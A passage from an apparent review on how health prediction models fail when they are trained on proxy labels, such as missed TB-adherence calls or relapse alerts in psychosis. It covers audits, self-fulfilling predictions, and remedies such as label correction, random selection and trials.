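Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group then accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the costs, so a health system that wanted only to find expensive patients could defend the original label. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

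Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Clinicians who review relapse alerts may do better, particularly if they know the patient, but this result is a reason to test that.

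The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers used a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The audit answers the first two of the four questions for a deployed model by showing that cost differed from need and that the model learned the difference. It does not answer the fourth, because the researchers did not measure whether the patients who missed out became sicker as a result. A similar audit of a relapse model trained on hospital admissions would compare the symptoms of patients who had the same score but different access to care.

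### When an alert prevents the relapse it predicted

Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the extra-care programme had not greatly changed the health measures they used to judge the algorithm. The problem was manageable because the programme covered only 1.3% of their observations. It is harder to avoid with relapse alerts, which are meant to change what happens next.

In the earlier invented example, a model monitored 1,000 patients, of whom 20 relapsed, and 14 of its 112 alerts were correct. Suppose nurses now phone everyone with an alert, and the calls prevent half of those 14 relapses.

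| Measure | Nobody acts on the alerts | Nurses phone everyone with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses | 20 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |
| Share of alerts that appear right | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| AUC of the alert | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The model appears to be getting worse because each prevented relapse is recorded as a false alarm. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures might stop using the model, and the seven relapses a month would return.

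The new data could also distort the next model's predictions. If the records do not include the calls, retraining will lower the risk scores of patients who stayed well because they were called. Unrecorded visits caused the same problem in the Mumbai adherence data.

Recording every call would help, but it would not solve the problem if nurses phoned everyone with a high score. The data would then contain no similar patients who went without a call, so developers could not tell whether a patient stayed well because of the call or would have stayed well without it.

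### When withheld care makes a prediction come true

Clinics usually use relapse alerts to give more help to patients at high risk. But a clinic with few places may reserve them for patients it expects to do well. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital that gives intensive physiotherapy mainly to the patients with the best predicted recovery from knee surgery. The others recover slowly because they get less help, and their poor recovery seems to confirm the predictions.

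*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling predictions and still have a good AUC.

In an invented example, a clinic gives weekly support to 1,000 people after a psychotic episode. Half of them, the regular responders, answer most of the check-ins on their phones. With support, 70% of regular responders and 50% of the others stay well for a year. Without it, 60% and 20% would. A model trained on the clinic's records correctly predicts that regular responders are more likely to stay well.

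The clinic then loses half its budget and has to choose which group to keep supporting.

| Outcome over a year | Support for everyone | Support for regular responders only | Support for the others only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular responders who stay well | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Others who stay well | 250 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Total who stay well | 600 | 450 | 550 |
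| AUC for predicting who stays well | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

If the clinic reserves its support for the patients with the better prognosis, 150 more people become ill, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The patients who lose support already have the worse prognosis, so withdrawing it widens the gap between the groups and makes them easier to tell apart. Supporting the other group instead would keep 100 more people well for the same money, but the AUC would fall to 0.55.

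Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They prove that if a treatment harms no group and clinicians give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model will be self-fulfilling, however well or badly it performed on past data.

A rising AUC can therefore accompany either benefit or harm. Under the proof's assumptions, which one it indicates depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now.

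| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers the clinic that cut its support, and the last covers the nurses' calls, for which a fall in AUC is a good sign.

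Calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match what happens, can reveal changes that AUC hides. The model in the example predicts that 50% of the irregular responders will stay well, but only 20% do after they lose support. A clinic that compared these figures would know something had changed. But good calibration is not evidence of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes had no effect on outcomes.

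These proofs apply to a simplified clinic where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the clinic previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real clinics already give some patients more care than others, and outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, but the researchers had no patient data. Their work shows that accuracy after deployment cannot answer the fourth question, whether patients are worse off, but it does not establish how often such harm occurs.

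### How staff and payers respond to a measure

The proofs do not cover the adversarial form of proxy failure, in which people change their behaviour because of the measure. Evidence from adherence records suggests that staff may do this, but it is incomplete. Urine tests in India contradicted some doses that staff had entered, and in the Ugandan trial, staff entries filled most of the gaps left by missing calls.

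Neither finding shows that staff falsified records, since staff may have believed what patients told them. The studies also cannot show whether pressure to report good results makes records less accurate, because neither compared clinics that face a target with clinics that do not, testing patients for the drug in both.

Payers can add to the pressure. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, includes refill-based adherence measures in its ratings of private insurance plans, and the ratings affect what it pays them. A plan can improve such a measure by helping patients who can't afford their tablets or who suffer side effects, which should increase the number of doses they take. It can also post a 90-day supply automatically, and a patient who leaves the package unopened would still count as having medicine available for 90 days.

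A health plan could also persuade patients who pay cash for a cheap drug to use their insurance instead, which would raise recorded adherence without changing what they take. Both routes are conjecture, not documented cases of proxy failure. Researchers cannot tell from refill records alone how much of any improvement came from these routes. For statins, they could check whether cholesterol fell as refills rose, since taking the tablets should lower it.

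There is better evidence that payers and regulators can misjudge providers. Obermeyer and colleagues cite studies in which judging hospitals by their rates of death or readmission penalised those that served poor or non-White patients. This can happen even when nobody manipulates the figures, because such rates partly reflect how ill or poor a hospital's patients are. An adherence target could similarly penalise a clinic whose patients share phones. If the clinic lost money as a result, it would have fewer staff to help patients who really had stopped treatment.

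### Patients who signal a dose they have not taken

The urine-test studies provide the clearest evidence that patients sometimes signal a dose without taking it. In India, nine nonadherent patients had called on all three days the researchers checked, and test errors would explain only one or two of them. In China, five patients with no drug in their urine had recently opened their pillbox.

It is unclear from these numbers why patients called without taking the drug. Some may have wanted to avoid a visit, while others may have called and then felt too sick to swallow the tablet. If avoiding visits is a common motive, the share of callers who have not taken the drug should rise when a programme begins visiting patients who do not call. Neither study compared patients before and after such a change, so the third question, whether stronger optimisation widens the gap, also remains open here.

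Even if few patients keep phoning every day after they stop taking the medicine, a model trained on calls cannot detect that they have stopped, so their risk scores will stay low.

### What people with psychosis expect from a relapse alert

A patient who expects a relapse alert to lead to unwanted treatment has a motive to hide symptoms. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people from six areas of the UK about a hypothetical system that would combine symptom questionnaires with phone and wearable data and alert clinicians to a likely relapse.

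Some participants feared that clinicians would overreact to an alert by forcing them into hospital or increasing their medication. These fears often came from experience. One woman recalled that three people came to detain her under mental health law after her mother misread the situation and phoned the care team. Another participant, who had received compulsory treatment, worried that the algorithm would "incriminate" them and said it was "sometimes best not to give all the information to psychiatrists".

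That remark shows a willingness to withhold information from clinicians. Another participant, talking about alerts sent to him rather than about avoiding hospital, said that in a certain mood an alert might make him switch off his phone more. Concealment is therefore a plausible consequence of relapse alerts, but the study includes no observed case of someone hiding a relapse from a monitoring system.

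If people did conceal symptoms, the effect on a model would depend on how they did it. Someone who answered every questionnaire as if well would lower their score, and the model might miss the relapse. Someone who switched off their phone would create a gap in the data, and a model that treats gaps as a warning might raise an alert, leading to the contact the person wanted to avoid. In either case, the data would differ from data collected in a research study where a high score had no consequences. In the speech study that began in 2026, for example, the treating clinicians will not see the scores, so participants have less reason to hide a change in how they feel.

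Some participants also warned that a false alert could itself make someone ill. They described a person who is told they are relapsing, worries about it constantly, and then deteriorates. If this happened to ten of the people who received the 98 false alerts in the example, the share of alerts that appeared correct would rise from 12.5% to 21%. The model would look more accurate because it had caused relapses. This is the case in the last row of the AUC table, where a rise indicates harm.

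There is also evidence against this concern. Eisner and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which monitoring for relapse reduced people's fear of it, provided they had suitable support. Many participants in the interviews also wanted alerts because they might not notice they were becoming ill. More were willing to share alerts with their clinical team than were not, and those who trusted their team worried less about mistakes. Others feared that busy clinicians would not respond to an alert, which could leave a person feeling rejected.

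Clinicians may value behavioural data as a check on what patients tell them, which is also why some patients distrust these data. In *Mental Health Professionals’ Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring* (Ball, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), several of the 59 NHS staff interviewed saw phone and wearable data this way. For example, location data could confirm or contradict a patient's claim not to have left the house for a week. Eisner and colleagues report that staff in earlier studies expected some people to exaggerate symptoms to get support and others to understate them to avoid treatment. Like the patients' remarks, these expectations concern what people might do, not what they were observed doing.

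The interviews have other limits. All the participants spoke English, people interested in digital monitoring may have been more likely to take part, and a minority did not fully understand how the algorithm would work. Three of the researchers had co-founded a company that develops digital tools for schizophrenia. Nobody was using the system, so the study cannot show how people would behave after months of real alerts.

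### Little follow-up of models in use

There is little evidence of what happens once these predictions steer care. In 2025, the biomedical informatics researcher Ian Simpson told the Science Media Centre that the NHS did not widely use AI models that predict patients' outcomes. The system that Eisner and colleagues described to their participants was still in development when they published in 2026. They considered the evidence for the accuracy of relapse prediction preliminary, and called for tests in large, independent groups of patients before health services adopt it.

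The evidence on models of nonadherence has a similar gap. Killian and colleagues tested LEAP only on past records, the ASCENT trials used no prediction model, and SAHELI concerns listening to health messages.

A useful follow-up of a relapse or nonadherence model in routine use would report which patients the model flagged, what staff did in response, and how those patients fared compared with similar patients whose clinicians had no access to the model. None of the studies described here does this, so they cannot show whether patients hide symptoms once alerts have consequences, or whether a fall in accuracy after deployment comes from a failing model or from staff preventing the relapses it predicted.

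## Remedies and what each requires

Developers can try to prevent proxy failure when they choose a label or train a model, mainly by reducing measurement error. Clinics can try to limit or reveal the damage from optimisation when they act on the model's scores or evaluate the results. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on models of relapse or nonadherence, so much of the case for them rests on theory, arithmetic and evidence from other fields.

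### A better label

The simplest remedy is to train on a label closer to the construct, such as the chronic conditions that Obermeyer and colleagues used in place of medical costs. That was possible because the hospital held diagnoses as well as bills. An adherence programme may have only a record of calls, in which case it can take a reference measurement from a random subsample of patients and use the results to correct the label for everyone:

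1. Choose patients and days at random, whether or not the patients have been calling.
2. Visit them without warning and test their urine for the drug.
3. In each group of patients, work out how many of the nonadherent ones were silent (s) and how many of the adherent ones were (f).
4. Train the model to predict silence, as before, and convert its predictions into risks of nonadherence.

The conversion reverses the earlier formula for label error. If P is the predicted chance of silence and r is the risk of nonadherence, then P = f + (s − f) × r, so

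r = (P − f) / (s − f).

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS, a Novel Cellphone-based Strategy for Monitoring* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports both rates by HIV status for the Indian patients whose calls and urine tests Subbaraman and colleagues later reanalysed. Thomas and colleagues counted patients as silent if their last call was more than three days before the visit. Brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

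| | Patients with HIV | Patients without HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 287 | 310 |
| Nonadherent by urine test | 17% | 7% |
| Nonadherent patients who were silent (s) | 66% (51–79%) | 48% (26–70%) |
| Adherent patients who were silent (f) | 35% (29–41%) | 26% (21–32%) |

Suppose an uncorrected model gives a patient with HIV and a patient without HIV the same 40% chance of silence, and so ranks them equally. The corrected risk of nonadherence is (0.40 − 0.35) / (0.66 − 0.35), or 16%, for the patient with HIV, and (0.40 − 0.26) / (0.48 − 0.26), or 64%, for the patient without it.

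The second figure is very uncertain. If s in patients without HIV were 70%, the top of its interval, their risk would be 32% instead of 64%. At the bottom of the interval, s equals f, so silence would be unrelated to adherence and the formula would divide by zero. The interval is wide because the 310 tests found only about 22 nonadherent patients. The next table shows how slowly the margin of error for s shrinks as a programme does more tests.

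| Urine tests in the group | Nonadherent patients found if 17% are nonadherent | Margin for s | Nonadherent patients found if 7% are nonadherent | Margin for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | ±23 points | 7 | ±37 points |
| 300 | 51 | ±13 points | 21 | ±21 points |
| 500 | 85 | ±10 points | 35 | ±17 points |
| 1,400 | 238 | ±6 points | 98 | ±10 points |

By contrast, 100 tests are enough to estimate f to within about 9 points in the group without HIV, because 93 of those patients are adherent.

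The correction also assumes that s and f are the same for everyone in a group. The patient without HIV might have a 40% chance of silence because the household shares a phone, and the formula would wrongly turn that into a 64% risk of nonadherence. The correction doesn't change the order of patients within a group either, so it can't help a nurse choose between two patients who both have HIV.

A programme that only needs to decide whom to visit could skip the correction and test a sample of silent patients. In the Indian data, 28% of silent patients with HIV were nonadherent, compared with 12% of those without HIV (p = 0.004), which is a good reason to visit silent patients with HIV first. But testing only silent patients misses those who call without taking their tablets.

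### The cost of reference tests

Subbaraman and colleagues paid about $10 for each imported urine test kit. They cite a British estimate that the chemicals cost about 10 cents per test in today's money, so local laboratories might do the tests far more cheaply. The home visits would then be the main expense.

Home visits also miss some patients. In the analysis by Thomas and colleagues, 22% of eligible patients either did not enrol or were not at home on repeated visits. Those who took part may have been more motivated, so the true rate of nonadherence was probably higher than the measured one. Some patients also need a different test, because this one detects isoniazid, and about 11% of people in India with previously untreated tuberculosis have a form that resists that drug.

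Patients may object that a surprise visit and a urine sample are intrusive, particularly if neighbours notice the visitor. However, testing a small random sample of patients may be enough. In a programme with 10,000 patients, 500 tests would affect one patient in twenty and cost about $5,000 in kits. If 12% of patients were nonadherent, the programme could measure that share to within about 3 points, and f to within about 4, but it could not measure s reliably in each of several groups. A sample of this size would therefore be enough to check how well the calls work overall, but not to correct individual risk scores.

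Some evidence suggests that patients would accept testing. Only 53 of the 832 eligible patients in the Indian study refused to take part, and Subbaraman and colleagues cite a study in which people taking a drug to prevent HIV found urine tests highly acceptable. They also warn that staff who respond judgmentally to a failed test can drive patients away from care. Testing at routine appointments would be cheaper and less intrusive than home visits, but patients could take a tablet just beforehand.

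For relapse, the reference measurement is a clinical interview, which takes longer than a urine test and finds fewer cases. If 2% of patients relapse in a month, 500 interviews would find about ten relapses. Researchers would do better to interview a smaller group regularly for a year or more, as several of the relapse studies did to obtain their labels.

### Several proxies at once

A programme might hope to avoid reference tests by combining several cheap proxies. This reduces error only to the extent that the proxies go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of k proxies equals the patient's true state plus an error with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv. Averaging the proxies divides the sum by k, and therefore its variance by k², so the average has an error variance of

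v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Averaging four proxies with independent errors reduces the error variance from v to 0.25v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.7v, and adding more proxies with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.6v. Calls, app sessions and replies to text messages probably have highly correlated errors, since a flat phone battery stops all three.

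In the Indian study, Subbaraman and colleagues tested a combination of three measures on real patients during the home visit: when the patient last missed a dose, how many doses the patient had missed in the past four days, and whether the right number of tablets remained. The combination identified 58% of nonadherent patients, compared with 52% when asking only about the last missed dose. But false alarms among adherent patients rose from 22% to 28%, and the AUC stayed at 0.65.

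Individually, the three measures missed 48%, 77% and 79% of nonadherent patients. If these misses had been independent, all three measures would have missed about 29% of patients (the product of the three shares), and together they would have caught about 71%. They actually caught fewer, which suggests that patients who gave a reassuring answer to one question often gave one to the other too.

Pharmacy refill dates might add more information to a call log than another question would, because they don't depend on the patient's phone being charged. Neither the refill dates nor the call log would reveal a patient who makes the calls and collects the tablets but doesn't take them.

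### Correcting the label during training

The correction described so far ignores treatment, which can change both a patient's health and the errors in the label. A patient who has just had a visit from a nurse may be more likely to take the tablets, and also more likely to phone on days without a dose. Guerdan and colleagues developed a training method that deals with label errors, treatment effects and selective treatment together. Applied to an adherence programme, it would work like this:

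1. Estimate s and f separately for patients who received a visit and those who did not.
2. Estimate each patient's chance of receiving a visit from the recorded features.
3. Train one model on the visited patients and another on the unvisited ones. Give more weight to patients who were unlikely to end up in their group, so that each group resembles the whole programme.
4. During training, replace the usual penalty for wrong predictions with one that allows for label errors.

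The new penalty makes the errors cancel out on average. Let L1 be the penalty a prediction would incur if the patient were nonadherent, and L0 the penalty if the patient were adherent. Ordinary training applies L1 to every silent patient and L0 to every caller. The corrected penalties are:

- Silent patient: [(1 − f) × L1 − (1 − s) × L0] / (s − f)
- Caller: [s × L0 − f × L1] / (s − f)

A nonadherent patient is silent with probability s and calls with probability 1 − s. Averaging the two penalties with these weights cancels the L0 terms and leaves L1. For an adherent patient, the average is L0. Over many patients, the model therefore receives the same penalties as if it had trained on urine tests.

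In a small dataset, the cancellation may be poor. With the Indian study's overall rates of 70% for s and 39% for f, the penalty is about 2 × L1 − 1 × L0 for a silent patient and about 2.3 × L0 − 1.3 × L1 for a caller. These large weights of opposite sign make training more sensitive to chance, and they grow as s approaches f.

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew every patient's true outcome with and without treatment. The table shows how accurately each kind of model predicted the outcome without treatment, using 60,000 cases and five combinations of label error rates.

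| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Corrects neither label errors nor treatment | 47–56% |
| Uses true outcomes but ignores treatment | 60–62% |
| Accounts for treatment but not label errors | 51–75% |
| Corrects both, with known error rates | 73–75% |
| Corrects both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Uses true outcomes without treatment (the ideal) | 77% |

When the error rates were known, the full correction came close to the ideal. But when false positives and false negatives were equally common, at 20% each, the model that didn't correct label errors did slightly better (75% against 73%). The method lost much of its advantage when the error rates were estimated.

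A second test used data from two real experiments, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job-training programme. The researchers added label errors at known rates and checked how well each model recovered the average effect of the insurance or training. When the error rates were known, their method did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The label errors were still artificial, so neither test shows how the method would perform on real missed calls.

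### Where the error rates come from

Guerdan and colleagues propose estimating s and f from known points, which they call anchors. The chance of silence rises in a straight line with the risk of nonadherence, so two anchors are enough to fix the line. An anchor can be a kind of patient who is certain to be adherent, whose chance of silence is f, or a kind who is certain to be nonadherent, whose chance of silence is s. It can also be the average chance of silence for the whole group, if the group's overall rate of nonadherence is known.

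In an invented example, the patients least likely to be silent have a 10% chance of being silent, and the programme assumes that they are all adherent. Overall, 16% of patients are silent, and urine tests find that 12% are nonadherent. Then f is 10%, and s is 0.10 + (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.12, or 60%. This method makes good use of a subsample, because 500 tests measure the overall rate of nonadherence far more precisely than they measure s directly. Even so, a margin of 3 points either way on the 12% means s could be anywhere from 50% to 77%.

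The correction can fail if its anchor is wrong. In the experiments with real data, the method did badly when it relied on the assumption that some people were certain to have the outcome. That assumption didn't fit the Oregon data, where the highest estimated risk was about 85%. The method did well when it combined the overall rate with the assumption that some people had no risk.

The same mistake would be easy to make with 99DOTS. A patient who has run out of tablets is certain to be nonadherent, but also has no new phone number to uncover, so will almost always be silent. Using such patients as the anchor would give an estimate of s near 100%, but s was only 70% among nonadherent patients in the urine-test study.

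The method also needs good treatment records. The features must include everything that affected both the choice of whom to visit and the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues consider the most demanding assumption. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of being visited and some chance of not being visited. Staff in Mumbai rarely recorded visits, so Killian and colleagues could not have used the method and instead left out periods when a visit was likely.

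### Acting less aggressively on a score

Pursuing extreme scores remains risky even with better training, because heavy-tailed errors can dominate those scores. Thomas and Uminsky mention one response, Taylor's 2016 proposal for "quantilizers", which choose at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest. A clinic with time for ten visits could draw ten patients at random from the 500 with the highest scores.

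In the earlier example of a clinic that ranks 10,000 patients by their phone use at night, suppose that 50 of the top 500 rank highest because they fell asleep with an app running. Only 1% of these 50 are relapsing, compared with 10% of the other 450. The clinic would find 0.1 relapses on average if it visited the top ten patients, and 0.9 if it visited ten chosen at random from the 500.

If the errors were normally distributed, the random draw would be a mistake because it would pass over the sickest patients. The ten highest scorers out of 10,000 would have deteriorated by about 3.4 units on average, compared with 2.1 for the top 500. Thomas and Uminsky also note that the approach depends on knowing which range of actions is safe to draw from. A clinic could instead cap the raw measurement, for example by counting any phone use beyond two hours a night as two hours. This would stop a few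 faulty logs from filling the top of the list, but it would also hide the difference between two hours of phone use and a sleepless night.

A random draw also lets the clinic learn whether its visits help, because the 490 patients who are not drawn form a fair comparison group.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also return no score when it has too little data on a patient, or when the data look unlike anything in its training set. This addresses the extremal mechanism, because a reply that takes three hours would produce no score rather than a very high one.

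Some relapse studies have in effect abstained by leaving out patients who supplied too little data. That protects a model's accuracy figures, but a clinic is still responsible for the patients without a score, some of whom may have stopped responding because they are ill. In the earlier example of two groups with 500 patients each, if the model did not score the households with shared phones, the clinic would make all 200 visits to the other group and find 20 nonadherent patients instead of 10. But 25 nonadherent patients in the households with shared phones would get no visit, so the clinic would need another way to check on patients without a score.

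For patients who take their tablets but rarely call, the second way could be a different device. A programme could test the urine of anyone who goes silent, and offer a pillbox or regular contact with a nurse to those who test positive for the drug. Among the 608 Indian patients, this would have required 259 tests, and the kits would have cost about $2,600. The tests would have identified 212 people who appeared to be taking their tablets, so further silence from them would be a poor reason for a visit.

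Those patients would still need monitoring, because one test covers only a day or two and can be wrong. At the test's known error rate, about six of the 212 might have been nonadherent. A pillbox may suit people without reliable phone access better, though the pillbox results Zary and colleagues reviewed ranged from very good in China to poor in a small Tanzanian study. No study described here has tested whether switching patients in this way improves their health on its own. The trial in Tibet moved patients who struggled with pillboxes to video, but only as part of a larger package.

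### Having a person ask first

Before staff send someone to a patient's home or change a prescription, they can phone the patient and ask what happened. This costs little and resolves many false alarms, but it can hide real problems if staff treat every answer as fact. In the Ugandan trial, including doses confirmed by health workers raised median recorded adherence from 58.4% to 99.4%, according to *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*. The patients may have taken nearly all those doses, but staff can't use a record that close to 100% to find patients who missed doses. In India, accepting patients' answers removed more than half of the nonadherent patients from the list.

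Subbaraman and colleagues point out that people rarely claim to have missed doses they took. Staff could therefore believe patients who say they missed a dose but treat a denial as unresolved. Of the patients who said they had missed a dose in the past week, 40% were nonadherent by the urine test. The database could store "patient says taken" separately from a logged dose, so that developers can later decide how much weight to give the patient's report.

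The same approach suits relapse alerts, because most are false and some patients fear forced treatment. A nurse who phones to ask how someone has been sleeping can learn about a night shift or a broken phone before anyone discusses medication. The nurse's judgement may be wrong too, particularly if the patient has a reason to hide symptoms.

### Comparing patients with and without the system

None of these precautions shows whether patients benefit. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing a prediction model amounts to a policy change, and that evaluations should measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. The most reliable way to do this is a randomised trial with a clinical outcome, such as relapses identified by interviewers who don't know which patients had alerts.

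The choice of comparison affects what a trial can show. Liu and colleagues draw on the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what an organisation would do without the model. Often it would apply simple priority rules. An adherence programme, for example, might visit whoever has missed the most calls. A trial with three groups could compare usual care, visits chosen by that rule, and the same number of visits chosen by the model. If the two visited groups did equally well, and both did better than usual care, the visits would have helped but the model would have added nothing. The studies of SAHELI's effect on health had no group chosen by a simple rule, so they could not separate the effect of the model's choices from the effect of the intervention itself.

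Researchers also need to record what staff do with the predictions. Liu and colleagues cite a large randomised pilot in which only some caseworkers could see a tool's recommendations for helping jobseekers, and those caseworkers largely ignored them. When staff ignore recommendations, outcomes may not differ between the groups even if the recommendations were good.

Trials of relapse alerts would have to be large. Suppose 20% of patients relapse in a year under usual care, and alerts reduce this to 15%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 900 patients in each group, many times more than most of the relapse prediction studies enrolled.

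Nobody yet knows whether relapse alerts do more good than harm, and patients in a comparison group would still receive their normal care, so withholding alerts from them is not clearly unethical. Where staff cannot respond to every alert, choosing at random among patients with similar scores also gives each of them a fair chance of a response. Staff should still see signs of immediate danger, such as a message about suicide, in both groups.

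The model can run in both groups while staff see its scores in only one. The group with hidden scores would then show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on its alerts.

### Tracking the proxy and the reference together

After a trial ends, patients and staff may change their behaviour. A programme can watch for this by continuing to test a random sample of patients and comparing the results with its call records.

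| Recorded calls | Doses by urine test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Adherence has improved |
| Rise | No change | Patients or staff are raising the record without more doses |
| Fall | No change | Patients are tired of calling |
| Fall | Fall | Adherence has worsened |

The second row would help answer the third of the four questions, whether stronger optimisation widens the gap between proxy and construct. If both the number of calls and the share of callers without the drug in their urine rose after the programme set a target for calls, that would be good evidence of proxy failure. The evidence would be stronger if the programme had introduced the target at randomly chosen clinics, with the others as a comparison.

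This kind of monitoring also needs many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in nonadherence from 12% to 8%, a programme would need about 880 tests before the change and 880 after it. A clinic that tests 20 patients a month would take years to collect that many. Several clinics could pool their results, though this might hide a problem at one of them.

### Audits and patients' accounts

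Thomas and Uminsky put some of these ideas into a general framework for reducing the harm from metrics. They recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. The 2022 version of their paper adds outside audits.

The paper advises against merging the metrics into a single score, because that score would become the new target. Its main example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The paper argues that seven measures are harder to manipulate than one, but it gives no evidence that the change improved the firm's work. An adherence programme could similarly report calls, refills, urine tests and deaths side by side.

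Health care offers better evidence for the value of qualitative accounts. After England set waiting-time targets for emergency departments, official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances, or cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap that large was a good reason to look into the official figures.

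Interviews can also explain a proxy failure found in quantitative data. In India, patients and staff described the poor phone signals and fatigue behind many missed calls. If developers had consulted them before choosing missed calls as a label, they might have recorded which patients had their own phone. The interviews with people with psychosis showed why some might hide symptoms from an alert system.

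*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) recommends mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, standard ways to report harm, and a role for the communities most likely to be harmed. It also recommends telling people when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them. Telling patients that they are being monitored for relapse would respect their choices but also make it easier for them to avoid detection.

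An audit can miss proxy failure if its scope is too narrow. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, a paper on hiring algorithms, observes that developers often decide in advance what auditors will examine, and that most audits look only for bias between legally protected groups. Auditors working within that scope might find that an adherence model predicts missed calls equally well for men and women, and approve the model without checking whether missed calls mean missed doses. They would need urine tests to check this, and clinical interviews to check a relapse model.
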